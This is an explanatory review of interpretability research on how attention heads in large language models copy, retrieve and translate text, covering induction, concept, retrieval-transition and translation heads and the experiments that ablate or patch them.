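Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving the model a sequence of random tokens twice. During the repeat, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token the first time (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, the model can't use familiar phrases to predict the next one, as it could predict "States" after "United".

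### A head that copies and translates

In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found many induction heads that could also translate. For example, they tested a head in layer 7 on the same sentence in English, then French, then German. In the French and German versions, the head attended to the earlier word that meant the same as the next word. The languages order their words differently, so the head's attention sometimes jumped around instead of advancing one word at a time.

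On random tokens, this head scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. A head in layer 21 that copies text literally scored 0.75 and 0.89. The translating head was therefore good at attending to the right token but did little to raise that token's logit. Similarly, in the temple sentence, the head didn't always directly raise the logit of the correct translation even when it attended to the matching word, although its overall contribution was positive.

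Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process the head's output first. That would make sense if the head passes on a word's meaning and later layers turn that meaning into a word. There are plenty of layers after layer 7 that could do this. But a low copying score shows only that the head isn't writing the token itself, not what it writes instead.

Two explanations have been proposed for why one head would both copy and translate. Literal copying may be a special case of translation, in which the model translates English into English. Alternatively, the head may just copy whatever earlier layers have put in a token's vector. If those layers give "temple" and "Tempel" similar vectors, a copying head can link the two words without a translation mechanism of its own.

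The researchers call these examples anecdotal, and they didn't remove heads from models of this size. The layer 7 head shows that one head can both copy and translate, but it doesn't show that the model needs this head to translate.

### Copying a whole word

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy a word's meaning as a unit. They call these concept induction heads, as opposed to token induction heads, which copy one token at a time.

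To tell them apart, the researchers used names and other expressions that the model splits into several tokens. Take "waxwing", a bird, which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing":

| Prompt | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | random tokens, then "w", "ax", "wing" | the same random tokens, then "w" |
| Corrupted | different random tokens | the same second half as in the clean prompt |

The correct next token is "ax", but only the clean prompt gives any reason to expect it. The researchers patched a head's clean output into the corrupted run at the last random token, just before the final "w". The score is the average change over 1,024 expressions:

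concept score = p("ax" | corrupted prompt, head patched) − p("ax" | corrupted prompt)

At the patched position, a token induction head would promote "w", which both prompts already contain. A head that raises the probability of "ax" must have passed on more of the word than "w". For the token score, the researchers replaced the words with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

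The effects were small. The top concept head in Llama-2-7B, (14, 1), raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011, and the next head's score was roughly a tenth of that. One reason may be that the patch is one position too early to affect the prediction directly, so another head has to carry the information forward. Heads can still be ranked by effects this small, but showing that the top heads matter requires a separate test.

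Attention patterns gave some support to the ranking. When the model was about to copy "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attended to "window" and the concept heads to "ane". The vector at "window" contains nothing about later tokens, so the meaning of the whole word is available only at its last token. Across all heads in Llama-2-7B, the concept score correlated with attention to the last token of a word (0.44), and the token score correlated with attention to the next token (0.63).

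The researchers also checked whether concept heads simply copy any group of several tokens. In each of the four models they studied, the largest effect on the second of two random tokens was at most a third of the largest effect on the second token of a real expression.

### Removing each kind of head

Feucht and colleagues then gave the models a numbered list of ten words in another language, followed by a numbered list of the English translations with the last one missing. Similar prompts asked for synonyms, antonyms or an exact copy of the list. The researchers removed the top-ranked heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages over random documents. In Llama-2-7B, the two kinds of head had very different effects:

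| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translating into English | accuracy drops | little change |
| Giving synonyms or antonyms | accuracy drops | little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | little change | fails |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |

The model could still copy English words after either removal, presumably because it can copy either the tokens or the meaning. The researchers saw models copy the meaning when they removed 32 token heads and asked for a copy of a sentence. Llama-2-7B paraphrased "in many cases have caught myself" as "I have caught myself many times". Llama-3-8B rewrote a short piece of Python code in a different style without changing what it did.

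Removing one kind of head harmed translation but not copying, and removing the other harmed copying but not translation. This is much better evidence than an attention pattern, because general damage to the model would not produce both results.

The separation was clearer in some models than in others. Removing the concept heads also harmed nonsense copying in OLMo-2-7B, and removing the token heads also harmed translation in Pythia-6.9B. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models were trained on at least 2 trillion, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its two kinds of head may still be partly fused. Some of OLMo's top concept heads had high token scores earlier in training, so they may have started as ordinary copying heads. Pythia's heads didn't clearly show this pattern. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, because their first token is also their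 last.

The numbered lists make it easy to find the word to translate. To fill in item 10, the model can look for the earlier "10." and read the word after it, which is exactly what an induction head does with a literal match. Only turning "saumons" into "salmon" requires meaning. The experiment therefore shows that concept heads help carry meaning, but it reveals little about how a model finds the right word when there are no numbers to match.

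### Patching meaning from one language pair to another

If concept heads copy meaning, their output should work in any language. Feucht and colleagues tested this with five-example word-translation prompts from *Separating Tongue from Thought*. One prompt translated "child" from Spanish into Italian, and another translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The researchers inserted the concept heads' outputs from the first prompt into the second, repeating this for each token the model generated.

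The model wrote the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had changed the meaning but not the output language. This worked best with about 80 heads, or 8 percent of those in Llama-2-7B. Results were similar in Llama-3-8B and with other sets of languages.

The researchers then patched function-vector heads, which they had ranked by how well their outputs trigger a task, and saw the opposite effect. When they inserted these heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model still translated the German word, but into English.

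If these models write English by default, the patch may have switched the output from Russian to English just by removing the signal for Russian. A switch to Italian would have required the heads to carry a signal for Italian, but patching in their outputs from the Spanish-to-Italian prompt didn't make the Japanese-to-Chinese prompt produce Italian. The evidence for the concept heads is stronger, because nothing in the receiving prompt could have suggested "child".

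Concept heads and function-vector heads partly overlap. In both Llama models, the top concept head was also the top function-vector head by a large margin. That head may carry both the word and the task, or it may affect so much of the model's output that it would rank high in almost any test.

### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads are another kind of copying head. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) found that these heads, fewer than 5 percent of the total, are largely responsible for retrieving information from a long text. Every long-context model in the study had them. In Llama-2-7B, twelve of them attended to the required information whatever the context, while others became active only in some contexts.

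The test for retrieval heads hides one sentence, the needle, in a long text and asks the model a question about it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that the model writes while the head gives most of its attention to the matching token in the needle. Only exact copies count, so a head gets no credit for linking "walk" to the German "Spaziergang".

Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to two languages in *Bridging Latent Reasoning and Target-Language Generation via Retrieval-Transition Heads*, which they later revised as *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*. The needle is in English and the answer has to be in another language. When the answer has to be in English, the needle is in Chinese. A language model matches each word of the answer to the needle, and the score becomes:

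retrieval-transition score = steps at which the head attends most to a matching needle token / number of tokens evaluated

If the model writes "Spaziergang" while a head attends most to "walk", that counts as a hit for the head. This measure closely resembles the one for token alignment heads, except that the matching token must receive the most attention in a long document instead of in one source sentence.

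The researchers call the high-scoring heads retrieval-transition heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, 3 to 8 percent of heads scored above 0.1, depending on the language. The top 50 were mostly in the middle layers, from 14 to 23, whereas 18 of the top 50 retrieval heads were in the last three layers. Feucht and colleagues found a similar arrangement, with concept heads mostly in the early-middle layers and token heads more scattered and often late. A model would need some layers after copying a meaning to turn it into a word, but it could copy a token at the very end.

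Many heads evidently respond both to exact matches and to translations, though the highest-ranked ones tend to specialise. The top 50 heads in the two rankings had 25 to 30 in common, compared with about 3 by chance. The researchers emphasise how little the rankings overlap, with only 2 of the top 15 heads appearing in both for English, German and Swahili. That is still more than chance, since Qwen2.5-7B has 784 heads and two random lists of 15 would share 0.3 heads on average.

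### How reliable are the matches?

A person fluent in English and Chinese checked the paper's main aligner, a Qwen3 model, on 1,644 pieces of Chinese words from 50 examples. Its precision was 0.67, so about a third of the links it proposed were wrong. The paper gives its recall, the share of true links it found, as 0.89 in one place and 0.87 in another.

One common error by the aligner was linking the model's own comments to the needle, even though they didn't translate anything in it. That could credit a head that keeps attending to the needle while the model writes about something else. When the aligner left a word unmatched, the annotator agreed 95.3 percent of the time.

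Retrieval-transition heads also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, but in these base models they were mainly heads for answering in English. Instruction tuning may develop the heads for other languages. It may also be that base models often ignore the request to answer in German, and so don't write the German words that a head needs to score a hit. Giving a base model the correct German answer one token at a time, as in the sentence experiments by Lasnier and colleagues, would distinguish between these explanations.

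### What happened when the researchers masked the heads

The researchers masked 25 heads at a time in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used four tests: MGSM (school maths problems), MMLU-ProX (multiple-choice exam questions), and MLQA and XQuAD (questions whose answers appear word for word in a passage). The table gives average scores across languages, out of 100:

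| Model and test | All heads active | 25 random heads masked | 25 retrieval heads masked | 25 retrieval-transition heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MGSM | 60.7 | 52.0 | 38.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama, MMLU-ProX | 29.3 | 25.5 | 12.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama, MLQA | 41.8 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 31.7 |
| Llama, XQuAD | 31.7 | 33.3 | 26.4 | 24.7 |
| Qwen, MGSM | 24.7 | 23.3 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen, MMLU-ProX | 36.6 | 36.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 |
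| Qwen, MLQA | 17.5 | 18.6 | 13.0 | 9.4 |
| Qwen, XQuAD | 10.3 | 10.0 | 7.6 | 6.0 |

Masking retrieval-transition heads lowered scores the most in every row, and the gap was even clearer with fewer heads masked. Masking 15 retrieval-transition heads cut Llama's MGSM score to 22.8, while masking 15 retrieval heads left it at 58.7, slightly above the 54.2 it scored with 15 random heads masked.

The averages have some exceptions. In Llama, masking retrieval heads hurt performance more than masking retrieval-transition heads on German MLQA and on German and Chinese XQuAD. Both tests require exact copying from a passage, which retrieval heads should be good at. But in English, masking retrieval-transition heads hurt performance far more on the same two tests, so the exceptions don't show a clear split between the tasks each kind of head supports.

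In each of these tests, the question, any passage and the answer are in the same language, because the researchers wanted to see whether the heads matter beyond cross-language tasks. They clearly do, since Llama's score on English maths problems fell from 73.2 to 3.6. The researchers take this as a sign that the heads turn the model's internal reasoning into words in any language, including English. But the heads could equally have a more basic function that translation also depends on, which may be why the search found them.

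The errors suggest that masking retrieval-transition heads damages something more basic than the ability to carry meaning across languages. The researchers collected the MMLU-ProX questions that Qwen answered correctly with all its heads but incorrectly after they masked either its retrieval heads or its retrieval-transition heads. They had another language model classify the errors, and a human annotator agreed with the classification in 39 of 50 cases. In German, 13 percent of the answers were incoherent after masking retrieval heads and 64 percent after masking retrieval-transition heads. In English, the figures were 10 and 31 percent. A model that had lost only the ability to carry meaning across languages should still write coherent English.

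### Did masking silence the heads?

There is a problem with the masking as the paper describes it. The researchers replace all of a head's attention scores with −1,000,000,000 before the softmax step, and say that this brings the head's attention close to zero everywhere. That would be true if they replaced only some of the scores. Softmax depends on the differences between scores, so when all n scores equal the same number c, each position gets:

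e^c / (n × e^c) = 1/n

The attention still adds up to 1 and is spread evenly over the text. In the toy head from the first section, each of the three tokens would get a third of the attention. The head would average the values (4, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) to get (1.67, 1.00), and add (1.67, 1.00, −0.67) to the residual stream, whereas a silent head would add nothing.

The researchers say they follow the method of the original retrieval-head paper. The notes to the *Retrieval Head* code (nightdessert, 2024) describe masking the head in the attention matrix or masking the query. If masking the query means setting it to zero, every dot product becomes zero and the attention is uniform again. But the code may instead set the attention weights to zero after the softmax step, which would make the head's output zero. The descriptions don't rule that out.

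The difference could matter a lot because many heads, at most positions, attend to an unimportant token, such as the one that marks the start of the text, and write almost nothing. If such a head has to average over the whole prompt, it may write a large and unfamiliar vector at every position, which could make the output incoherent. Masking random heads in the same way did much less damage, so the masking alone can't explain the results. But later layers may respond more strongly to some heads than to others, so the drops could partly measure how disruptive a head's abnormal output is. Setting the outputs to zero, or to their averages as Feucht and colleagues did, would settle the question.

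### How much of translation is copying?

Feucht and colleagues' patching experiment is the best support for the idea that some translation heads copy meaning instead of tokens. They moved a word's meaning between prompts with no language in common, and the model expressed that meaning in the language of the receiving prompt.

Translation heads are less like induction heads in how they find what to copy. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. If a model has translated "She" in "She often reads novels" as "Elle", the next French word is "lit" ("reads"), but a head that only followed the source order would attend to "often". The head in layer 7 did follow changes in word order, so its query must reflect more than the last word translated, perhaps including what French grammar requires next. Nobody has shown where that information comes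 from. Repeating the patching experiment mid-sentence, where the word order changes, would show whether concept heads carry the right meaning there too.

The signals from language heads and equivalence heads don't fit the copying account, because the same fixed vectors triggered translations of many different sentences. Some translation heads are therefore copying heads in the wide sense of the term, while others direct what the model does with the copied content.

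## Are the heads used only for translation?

A head that passes on the meaning of a word could help with any task that requires understanding text. For single words, Feucht and colleagues found that removing concept induction heads harmed performance on synonym and antonym tasks as well as translation. Brinton and colleagues propose something similar for whole sentences. Their interlingua hypothesis is named after the idea of a representation of meaning that doesn't belong to any one language. It holds that a model translates by converting the source sentence into internal features that it uses across languages and tasks, then generating the target sentence from those features.

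Such a model would only need to read each source language and write each target language, without separate mechanisms for pairs such as German to French and Turkish to Hindi. Designers of earlier translation systems tried to build an interlingua, for example by adding a layer that all the languages shared. In some of those systems, fully shared representations did worse than ones with parts reserved for particular languages. Brinton and colleagues ask whether a shared space also arises in ordinary language models, which aren't designed to have one.

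If translation relies on a model's general abilities in each language, then those abilities, measured separately, should predict how well it translates between the languages. Heads that matter for translation should also matter for tasks in a single language. And when a model knows a language poorly, training it on ordinary text in that language should improve its translation by much of the amount that training on translations would.

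### Earlier evidence for a shared space

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 models non-English prompts with only one correct next token and tracked the vector at the final position across layers. When they decoded the vector partway through the model, it favored English words, and the target language took over only near the end. They concluded that the model's concept space lies closer to English than to other languages, a weaker claim than that the model thinks in English. Decoding also shows only which words a vector resembles, so it doesn't establish how the model uses the vector.

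*Separating Tongue from Thought* tested this by changing the vectors. In one example, the first prompt asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the second asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. The researchers took the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt and inserted it at the same layer of the second. In Llama-2-7B, the answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Answer |
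|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

By layer 12, the last position therefore contains the output language but not yet the word's meaning, which arrives a few layers later. Patching at the source word instead of the last position produced the remaining combination, "book" in Chinese. The order may depend on the task. The paper cites research on factual questions in which the meaning arrived first.

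The researchers also tested a task other than translation, writing dictionary definitions. They averaged the vectors for a concept over several languages and inserted the average into a prompt that asked for a definition. The model's definitions were at least as close to the reference definitions as the ones it wrote when asked directly. Vectors taken from translation prompts worked about as well as vectors taken from definition prompts, so the model seems to represent a concept in much the same way for both tasks.

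All these concepts were simple and had common names. The paper did not study words that have no close equivalent in many languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. The patches also replaced the whole residual stream, so they don't show which heads put the meaning there.

### Swapping the source sentence

To find those heads, Brinton and colleagues gave the model two example translations and a new source sentence, followed by the name of the target language and a colon. They then compared two versions of this prompt. One contained the source sentence that matched a reference translation from FLORES, and the other contained a different sentence. The reference translation stayed the same, and they measured how much more likely it was after the matching source:

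M = ln p(reference | matching source) − ln p(reference | different source)

The probability of the whole translation is the product of its token probabilities, each computed with the correct previous tokens supplied. Suppose the reference has three tokens. After the matching source, their probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.36. After the other source, they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.012. The reference is 30 times as likely after the matching source, so M is ln 30, or 3.4.

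A head's effect is the change in M when its output after the wrong sentence is replaced with its output after the right one. A positive effect means the head makes the correct translation more likely. Each output comes from a single sentence, so it keeps the content that Lasnier and colleagues mostly removed by averaging. Signals for the task and the languages largely cancel out.

The researchers changed each head's output only at the final colon, before the model had written any of the translation. A head that looks up each source word as the translation proceeds acts mainly at later positions, which this test does not change. The method is therefore best at finding heads that gather the sentence's content in advance.

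### Attribution patching

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and Brinton and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts for each of 56 translation directions. Patching every head for every pair would take about 5.7 million runs. They instead used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects for one pair from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients:

estimated effect = gradient · (output with matching source − output with different source)

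Suppose the head writes (3, 1) with the matching source and (1, 2) with the other, and the gradient of M is (0.5, 0.2). The estimate is:

0.5 × (3 − 1) + 0.2 × (1 − 2) = 0.8

By this estimate, the head's matching output makes the reference translation e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as likely.

The estimate assumes that M changes at a constant rate between the two outputs, which is often false because probabilities level off near 1. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the head's output is a single number z, the amount by which the correct token's logit exceeds the other's. The correct token's probability is then 1/(1 + e^−z). With the matching source, z is 4 and the probability is 0.982. With the other source, z is −2 and the probability is 0.119. The real effect is ln(0.982/0.119), or 2.11. At z = 4 the gradient is only 0.018, so the estimate is 0.018 × 6 = 0.11, about a twentieth of the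 real effect. Using the gradient at z = −2 would give 5.28, which is far too high.

Brinton and colleagues take the gradient in the run with the matching source, where the model is often confident. Their estimates could therefore miss heads that supply information the model uses to become confident. Maka and colleagues used gradients only to shortlist heads, which they then tested directly. Brinton and colleagues also tested their top-ranked heads by removing them, which shows whether those heads matter but can't reveal any that the ranking missed.

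### Do the heads respond to any change of sentence?

Changing the source sentence also changes many things unrelated to translation, such as the sentence's length and topic, so Brinton and colleagues repeated the measurement in three control conditions. In the first, the reference sentence was in the target language but matched neither source. In the second, the source and target languages were the same, so the correct answer was a copy of the source. The third also used one language, but the reference matched neither source.

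The table shows the average size of the estimated effect, ignoring its sign, for some of the top heads:

| Model and head | Translation | Unrelated sentence | Copying | Unrelated sentence, one language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (13, 18) | 1.076 | 0.204 | 0.137 | 0.045 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (13, 0) | 0.843 | 0.162 | 0.102 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (14, 29) | 0.751 | 0.130 | 0.084 | 0.017 |
| Aya-23-8B (15, 19) | 0.867 | 0.224 | 0.179 | 0.057 |
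| Aya-23-8B (18, 25) | 0.436 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.020 |

Across all heads in Llama, the average effect in translation was 3.0 times the effect with an unrelated sentence. For the top ten heads, it was 5.2 times. In Aya, a model trained specifically to be multilingual, the ratios were 2.5 and 4.3. The top-ten ratios are higher partly because the researchers ranked the heads by the gap between these same two effects. This selection doesn't affect the ratios across all heads.

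The small effects in the copying condition are harder to interpret because attribution patching underestimates effects most when the model predicts a token with near certainty. After two copied sentences, the model probably predicts each token in the third this way, so the heads may contribute more to copying than the table shows.

The strongest heads are in layers 13 and 14 in Llama and in layers 15 to 20 in Aya, around the middle of each model. The top head in Llama had an effect 60 to 162 times that of the median head, depending on the translation direction.

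Brinton and colleagues conclude that the heads do more than help the model write fluently in the target language, and the first control supports this. The controls show that the heads respond to a match between source and target. But every condition used a prompt laid out like a translation or a copy, so the controls don't show whether the heads would respond equally to a match between, say, an English article and its English summary.

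### Removing ten heads

To see whether other tasks need these heads, the researchers picked the ten with the largest positive effects for each of eight target languages. They replaced each head's output with its average over translation prompts, then did the same to ten random heads from the same layers for comparison.

BLEU fell for all eight languages in both models, by about twice as much as with the random heads. Since the averages came from translation prompts, they would have kept any signal to translate that all the prompts share. The loss therefore suggests that the heads carry information about the particular sentence.

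The same heads also mattered for GlobalMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many languages. Here the measure was a margin:

margin = ln p(correct answer) − ln p(a randomly chosen wrong answer)

Removing the ten heads reduced the margin between the correct and wrong answers more than removing random heads did, which means the heads were helping. A smaller margin doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.1, the margin is ln(0.6/0.1), or 1.79. If the probabilities change to 0.5 and 0.2, the margin falls to 0.92, but the model still prefers the correct answer.

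The paper describes only averages over translation prompts. If the researchers also used those averages for the exam questions, they gave the model outputs typical of translation while it was answering questions. Lasnier and colleagues showed that such averages can push a model to translate, so part of the damage might come from that push.

The result shows that the two tasks share heads, but this could also happen without an interlingua, which requires the languages to share features. Before translating a sentence or choosing an answer, a model has to gather the content of a long prompt at its last token. A head that does this would help with both tasks even if the features it gathered were specific to one language.

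### A test of grammar

MultiBLiMP tests grammar in many languages with pairs of sentences, such as "the dogs sleep" and "the dogs sleeps". The margin is the difference between the log-probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical versions. The researchers removed the ten heads that most favored the correct translation and, separately, the ten that most reduced its probability:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Aya-23-8B |
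|---|---|---|
| Average margin with all heads | 8.64 | 7.08 |
| Change after removing heads that favor the translation | −0.092 | −0.026 |
| Change after removing random heads from the same layers | −0.069 | −0.045 |
| Change after removing heads that reduce its probability | +0.179 | +0.072 |
| Change after removing random heads from the same layers | −0.006 | −0.024 |

Removing the heads that favor the correct translation cut Llama's margin by only about 1 percent. In Aya, removing random heads lowered the margin more than removing these heads did. Brinton and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is no larger than for random heads, but point out that the margin fell in all eight languages in both models. That is weak support, because removing random heads also lowered it in seven of the eight languages in each model.

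The heads with negative effects, which make the correct translation less likely, provide better evidence. Removing them raised the grammar margin in every language in both models, which removing random heads did not do. These heads therefore also seem to weaken the model's preference for grammatical sentences. But they might simply reduce the model's confidence in whatever it is about to write. In that case they would affect almost any task, and we could infer little from them about whether translation and grammar share features.

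### What if random heads do half the damage?

If removing the ten chosen heads lowers the BLEU score by 10 points and removing ten random heads from the same layers lowers it by 5, the chosen heads are more important. But half of the loss might have occurred whichever heads the researchers removed.

One explanation is that replacing any ten heads in the middle of the model disrupts the layers after them. Only the extra 5 points would then be evidence about the chosen heads. Another is that many heads in these layers help with translation, and the chosen ten are only the strongest. Replacing random heads would then do damage for the same reason as replacing the chosen ones.

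The second explanation is plausible for Llama. The ten heads with the largest translation-specific effects are all in layers 13 and 14, which have only 64 heads in total. If the removed heads were all in those layers too, ten heads chosen at random from them would include one or two of the removed heads on average, unless the researchers excluded them. Several of the other random heads could rank just below the top ten. Drawing the control only from heads with almost no estimated effect would help show how much of the damage is general disruption.

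Removing random heads did less damage in other experiments. It made almost no difference in the word-translation test by Zhang and colleagues, although the random heads were not restricted to the same layers as the chosen ones. In Huang's copying experiment, random heads from the same layers, removed one at a time, did only about an eighth as much damage as the chosen ones. A same-layer control can therefore show a much larger difference between chosen and random heads than Brinton and colleagues found, although the models and tasks were very different.

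### Predicting translation from single-language scores

The other two predictions don't involve individual heads. For one of them, Brinton and colleagues tried to predict BLEU for each pair of 18 languages from the model's score in each language separately:

BLEU = a × source-language score + b × target-language score + c

They fitted a, b and c to the data and measured R², the share of the variation in BLEU that the formula accounts for. With GlobalMMLU accuracy as the score, R² was 0.739 for Llama and 0.510 for Aya. With MultiBLiMP accuracy, it was lower, at 0.294 for Llama and 0.235 for Aya, partly because many languages were already close to the maximum score.

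The researchers then added the product of the two exam scores as a term, to allow for effects specific to a pair of languages. R² rose only from 0.739 to 0.741 for Llama and stayed at 0.510 for Aya. But the product can't capture most such effects, such as Spanish to Portuguese perhaps being easy because the languages are closely related.

A second analysis deals with this better by giving each of 24 languages one adjustment as a source and another as a target. For example, if the average BLEU is 25, French as a source adds 3 and German as a target subtracts 2, the predicted score from French to German is 26. These adjustments accounted for 93 percent of the variation in scores for Llama and 88 percent for Aya, which leaves at most 7 and 12 percent for effects specific to a language pair.

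The target language mattered far more than the source. In Llama, the variance in average BLEU was 9.3 times as large across target languages as across source languages. Writing may be harder for the model than reading. But Brinton and colleagues accept that the difference could also come from BLEU itself, which may give systematically lower scores in some languages, such as those in which words take many different endings.

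The results fit the interlingua hypothesis, but they would also fit a model with a separate mechanism for each language pair. If each mechanism worked well only when the model had seen plenty of text in both languages, the scores for individual languages would still predict translation quality. Only experiments that change the model can distinguish between these possibilities.

### Learning Xhosa without translations

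For the last prediction, the researchers trained two models on 100 million tokens to improve their Xhosa, a South African language that both knew poorly. One version of each model trained on ordinary text, 80 percent in Xhosa and the rest in English, French and German. The other trained on Xhosa sentences paired with English translations. Aya-23-8B was available only in an instruction-tuned version, so the researchers used the smaller TinyAya-3B instead. The table gives BLEU scores:

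| Direction | Model | Before | Ordinary text | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa to English | Llama-3.1-8B | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| Xhosa to English | TinyAya-3B | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |
| English to Xhosa | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 |
| English to Xhosa | TinyAya-3B | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 |
| French to English | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.27 | 42.28 | 38.87 |
| French to English | TinyAya-3B | 40.70 | 40.26 | 38.11 |

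Ordinary text improved Llama's Xhosa-to-English translation 99 percent as much as translations did, and TinyAya's 73 percent as much. The hypothesis predicts this because the models could already write English, so once they could read Xhosa better, they could translate it better.

The 99 percent is probably too high. Training on translations also lowered Llama's French-to-English score by 4.4 points, which suggests that it damaged the model's general ability to translate into English. Without that damage, the Xhosa score might have been higher than 24.88. Only the version trained on ordinary text had extra French and German data to prevent forgetting, and Brinton and colleagues say that adding it to the version trained on translations might have helped too.

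In the opposite direction, Llama got only 38 percent of the gain from ordinary text. TinyAya did slightly better with ordinary text than with translations, but all the translations into Xhosa were poor, with scores below 5. When the researchers repeated the experiment with German and Thai in Llama, neither kind of training consistently improved the results. They suggest the model had already seen plenty of both languages.

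The experiment provides no direct evidence about heads, because the researchers don't report searching for translation heads after the training. If they had found that the same ten heads had become better at passing on Xhosa sentences, the results would support each other much more strongly. The hypothesis also applies only to fully trained models. A model may still need to see translations during its original training to form shared features.

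### Do token alignment heads have other uses?

Liu and colleagues seem to reach a different conclusion, because removing token alignment heads harmed translation more than other multilingual tasks. PaperNotes' unsigned summary of the paper by Liu and colleagues gives more detail:

| Task | Effect of removing the heads |
|---|---|
| Translating FLORES sentences | a loss of up to about 17 BLEU points |
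| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) or answering science questions (ARC) | a loss of up to about 10 points |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) or picking a likely cause or effect (XCOPA) | little change, often less than from removing random heads |

According to the same summary, Llama-3.1-8B copied the English source word for word after the researchers masked its top 30 alignment heads. The model could therefore still read and repeat the sentence, but it had lost either the ability to translate it or the signal to do so.

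According to the summary, the researchers also used the heads to choose training data. They measured how much harder each text became to predict with the heads masked, and selected the 1.3 percent of multilingual text most affected. Showing a small model this text more often raised its translation score on chrF++, a measure based on matching characters, from 43.87 to 46.68. Leaving the text out lowered the score to 41.33. Scores on other multilingual tasks barely changed either way. This suggests that the heads are specialised, although the selected text may simply contain more translations.

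The results are compatible with the findings of Brinton and colleagues. Removing heads can harm translation disproportionately and still harm other tasks, and Brinton and colleagues say that the heads they identified are not completely task-agnostic. In both studies, removing the heads affected exam or science questions but had little effect on some simpler judgements about sentences.

The damage to translation is also hard to compare with the damage to other tasks, because the tasks use different scales. If BLEU falls from 30 to 13, the loss is 57 percent. A fall in accuracy from 50 to 40 percent on a four-option test looks much smaller, at 20 percent, but guessing would score 25 percent, so the model has lost 40 percent of its 25-point lead over guessing. Tests with fewer options leave less room to fall. A model that scores 55 percent on XCOPA, which has two options, can lose only 5 points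 before it does no better than guessing.

The two studies disagree most clearly on the effect of disabling random heads, which did little damage in one study and half as much as disabling the chosen heads in the other. Brinton and colleagues drew their random heads from the same layers as the chosen heads, while Liu and colleagues drew theirs from outside the group of alignment heads. A random head from the first or last layers is less likely to help with translation than one from the middle layers.

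The two groups of heads may also do different jobs. Heads that gather a sentence's content before the model starts writing could help with many tasks, whereas heads that match words across languages would be less useful in a task that uses only one language. However, the retrieval-transition heads in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* also match words across languages, and masking them almost eliminated Llama's ability to solve maths problems in English, although the masking method may have exaggerated the damage.

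A single head can also have more than one function. Maka and colleagues found heads that attend to several kinds of related words when translating in context, and link this overlap to how well a model generalises. If such a head is useful for both translation and exam questions, removing it would harm both tasks even if it passed on different information in each. Patching the head's output from a translation prompt into a question about another sentence would test whether the two tasks use the same information. If the answer changed to fit the sentence from the translation prompt, the head would be passing on content that both tasks can use.

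## Are the same heads used for every pair of languages?

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, and translating between 24 languages involves 552 directions. If every direction had its own heads, there would be fewer than two for each, so some sharing is inevitable. All directions might use the same few heads, or the model might have separate heads for each language that it uses whenever it reads or writes that language.

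### How much do the lists overlap?

Three groups of researchers ranked heads separately for many directions and compared the results, but their figures measure different things:

| Study | Directions | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | into and out of Chinese | crucial heads in common when two directions share a source or target language | over 60% |
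| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | into and out of Chinese | crucial heads in common between the two directions of one pair | over 70% |
| Brinton and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 56, between eight languages | heads in the top 20 for every direction | some heads qualify |
| Brinton and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B | the same 56 | how many of the ten heads with the largest translation-specific effects are in the top 30 for every direction | 9 in Llama, 7 in Aya |
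| Lasnier and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B | 20, all with English on one side | whether the same 5 to 10 heads stand out on a heatmap of each direction | largely yes |

The first two figures depend on what "overlap" means. If two lists of 50 heads share 30, the overlap is 60 percent of each list, but the Jaccard index is 30/70, or 0.43. Zhang and colleagues also used a threshold instead of a fixed list length, so one direction can have more crucial heads than another. If one list has 50 heads and the other consists of 30 of those heads, the overlap is 100 percent of the shorter list and 60 percent of the longer.

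Brinton and colleagues set a stricter test, since a head has to rank high in 56 separate lists. Each head's effect also nearly always had the same sign, so a head that made the correct translation more likely in one direction did so in almost all the others. Hebrew and Hindi differed most from the other languages. The result for the top ten heads is a little less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose them by their average effect over all 56 directions, which favors heads that matter in many directions.

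Testing heads only at the colon before the translation begins may also favor shared heads, because the model has to do much the same thing there for any pair of languages. A head that helped with German word order halfway through a sentence would not appear in the results.

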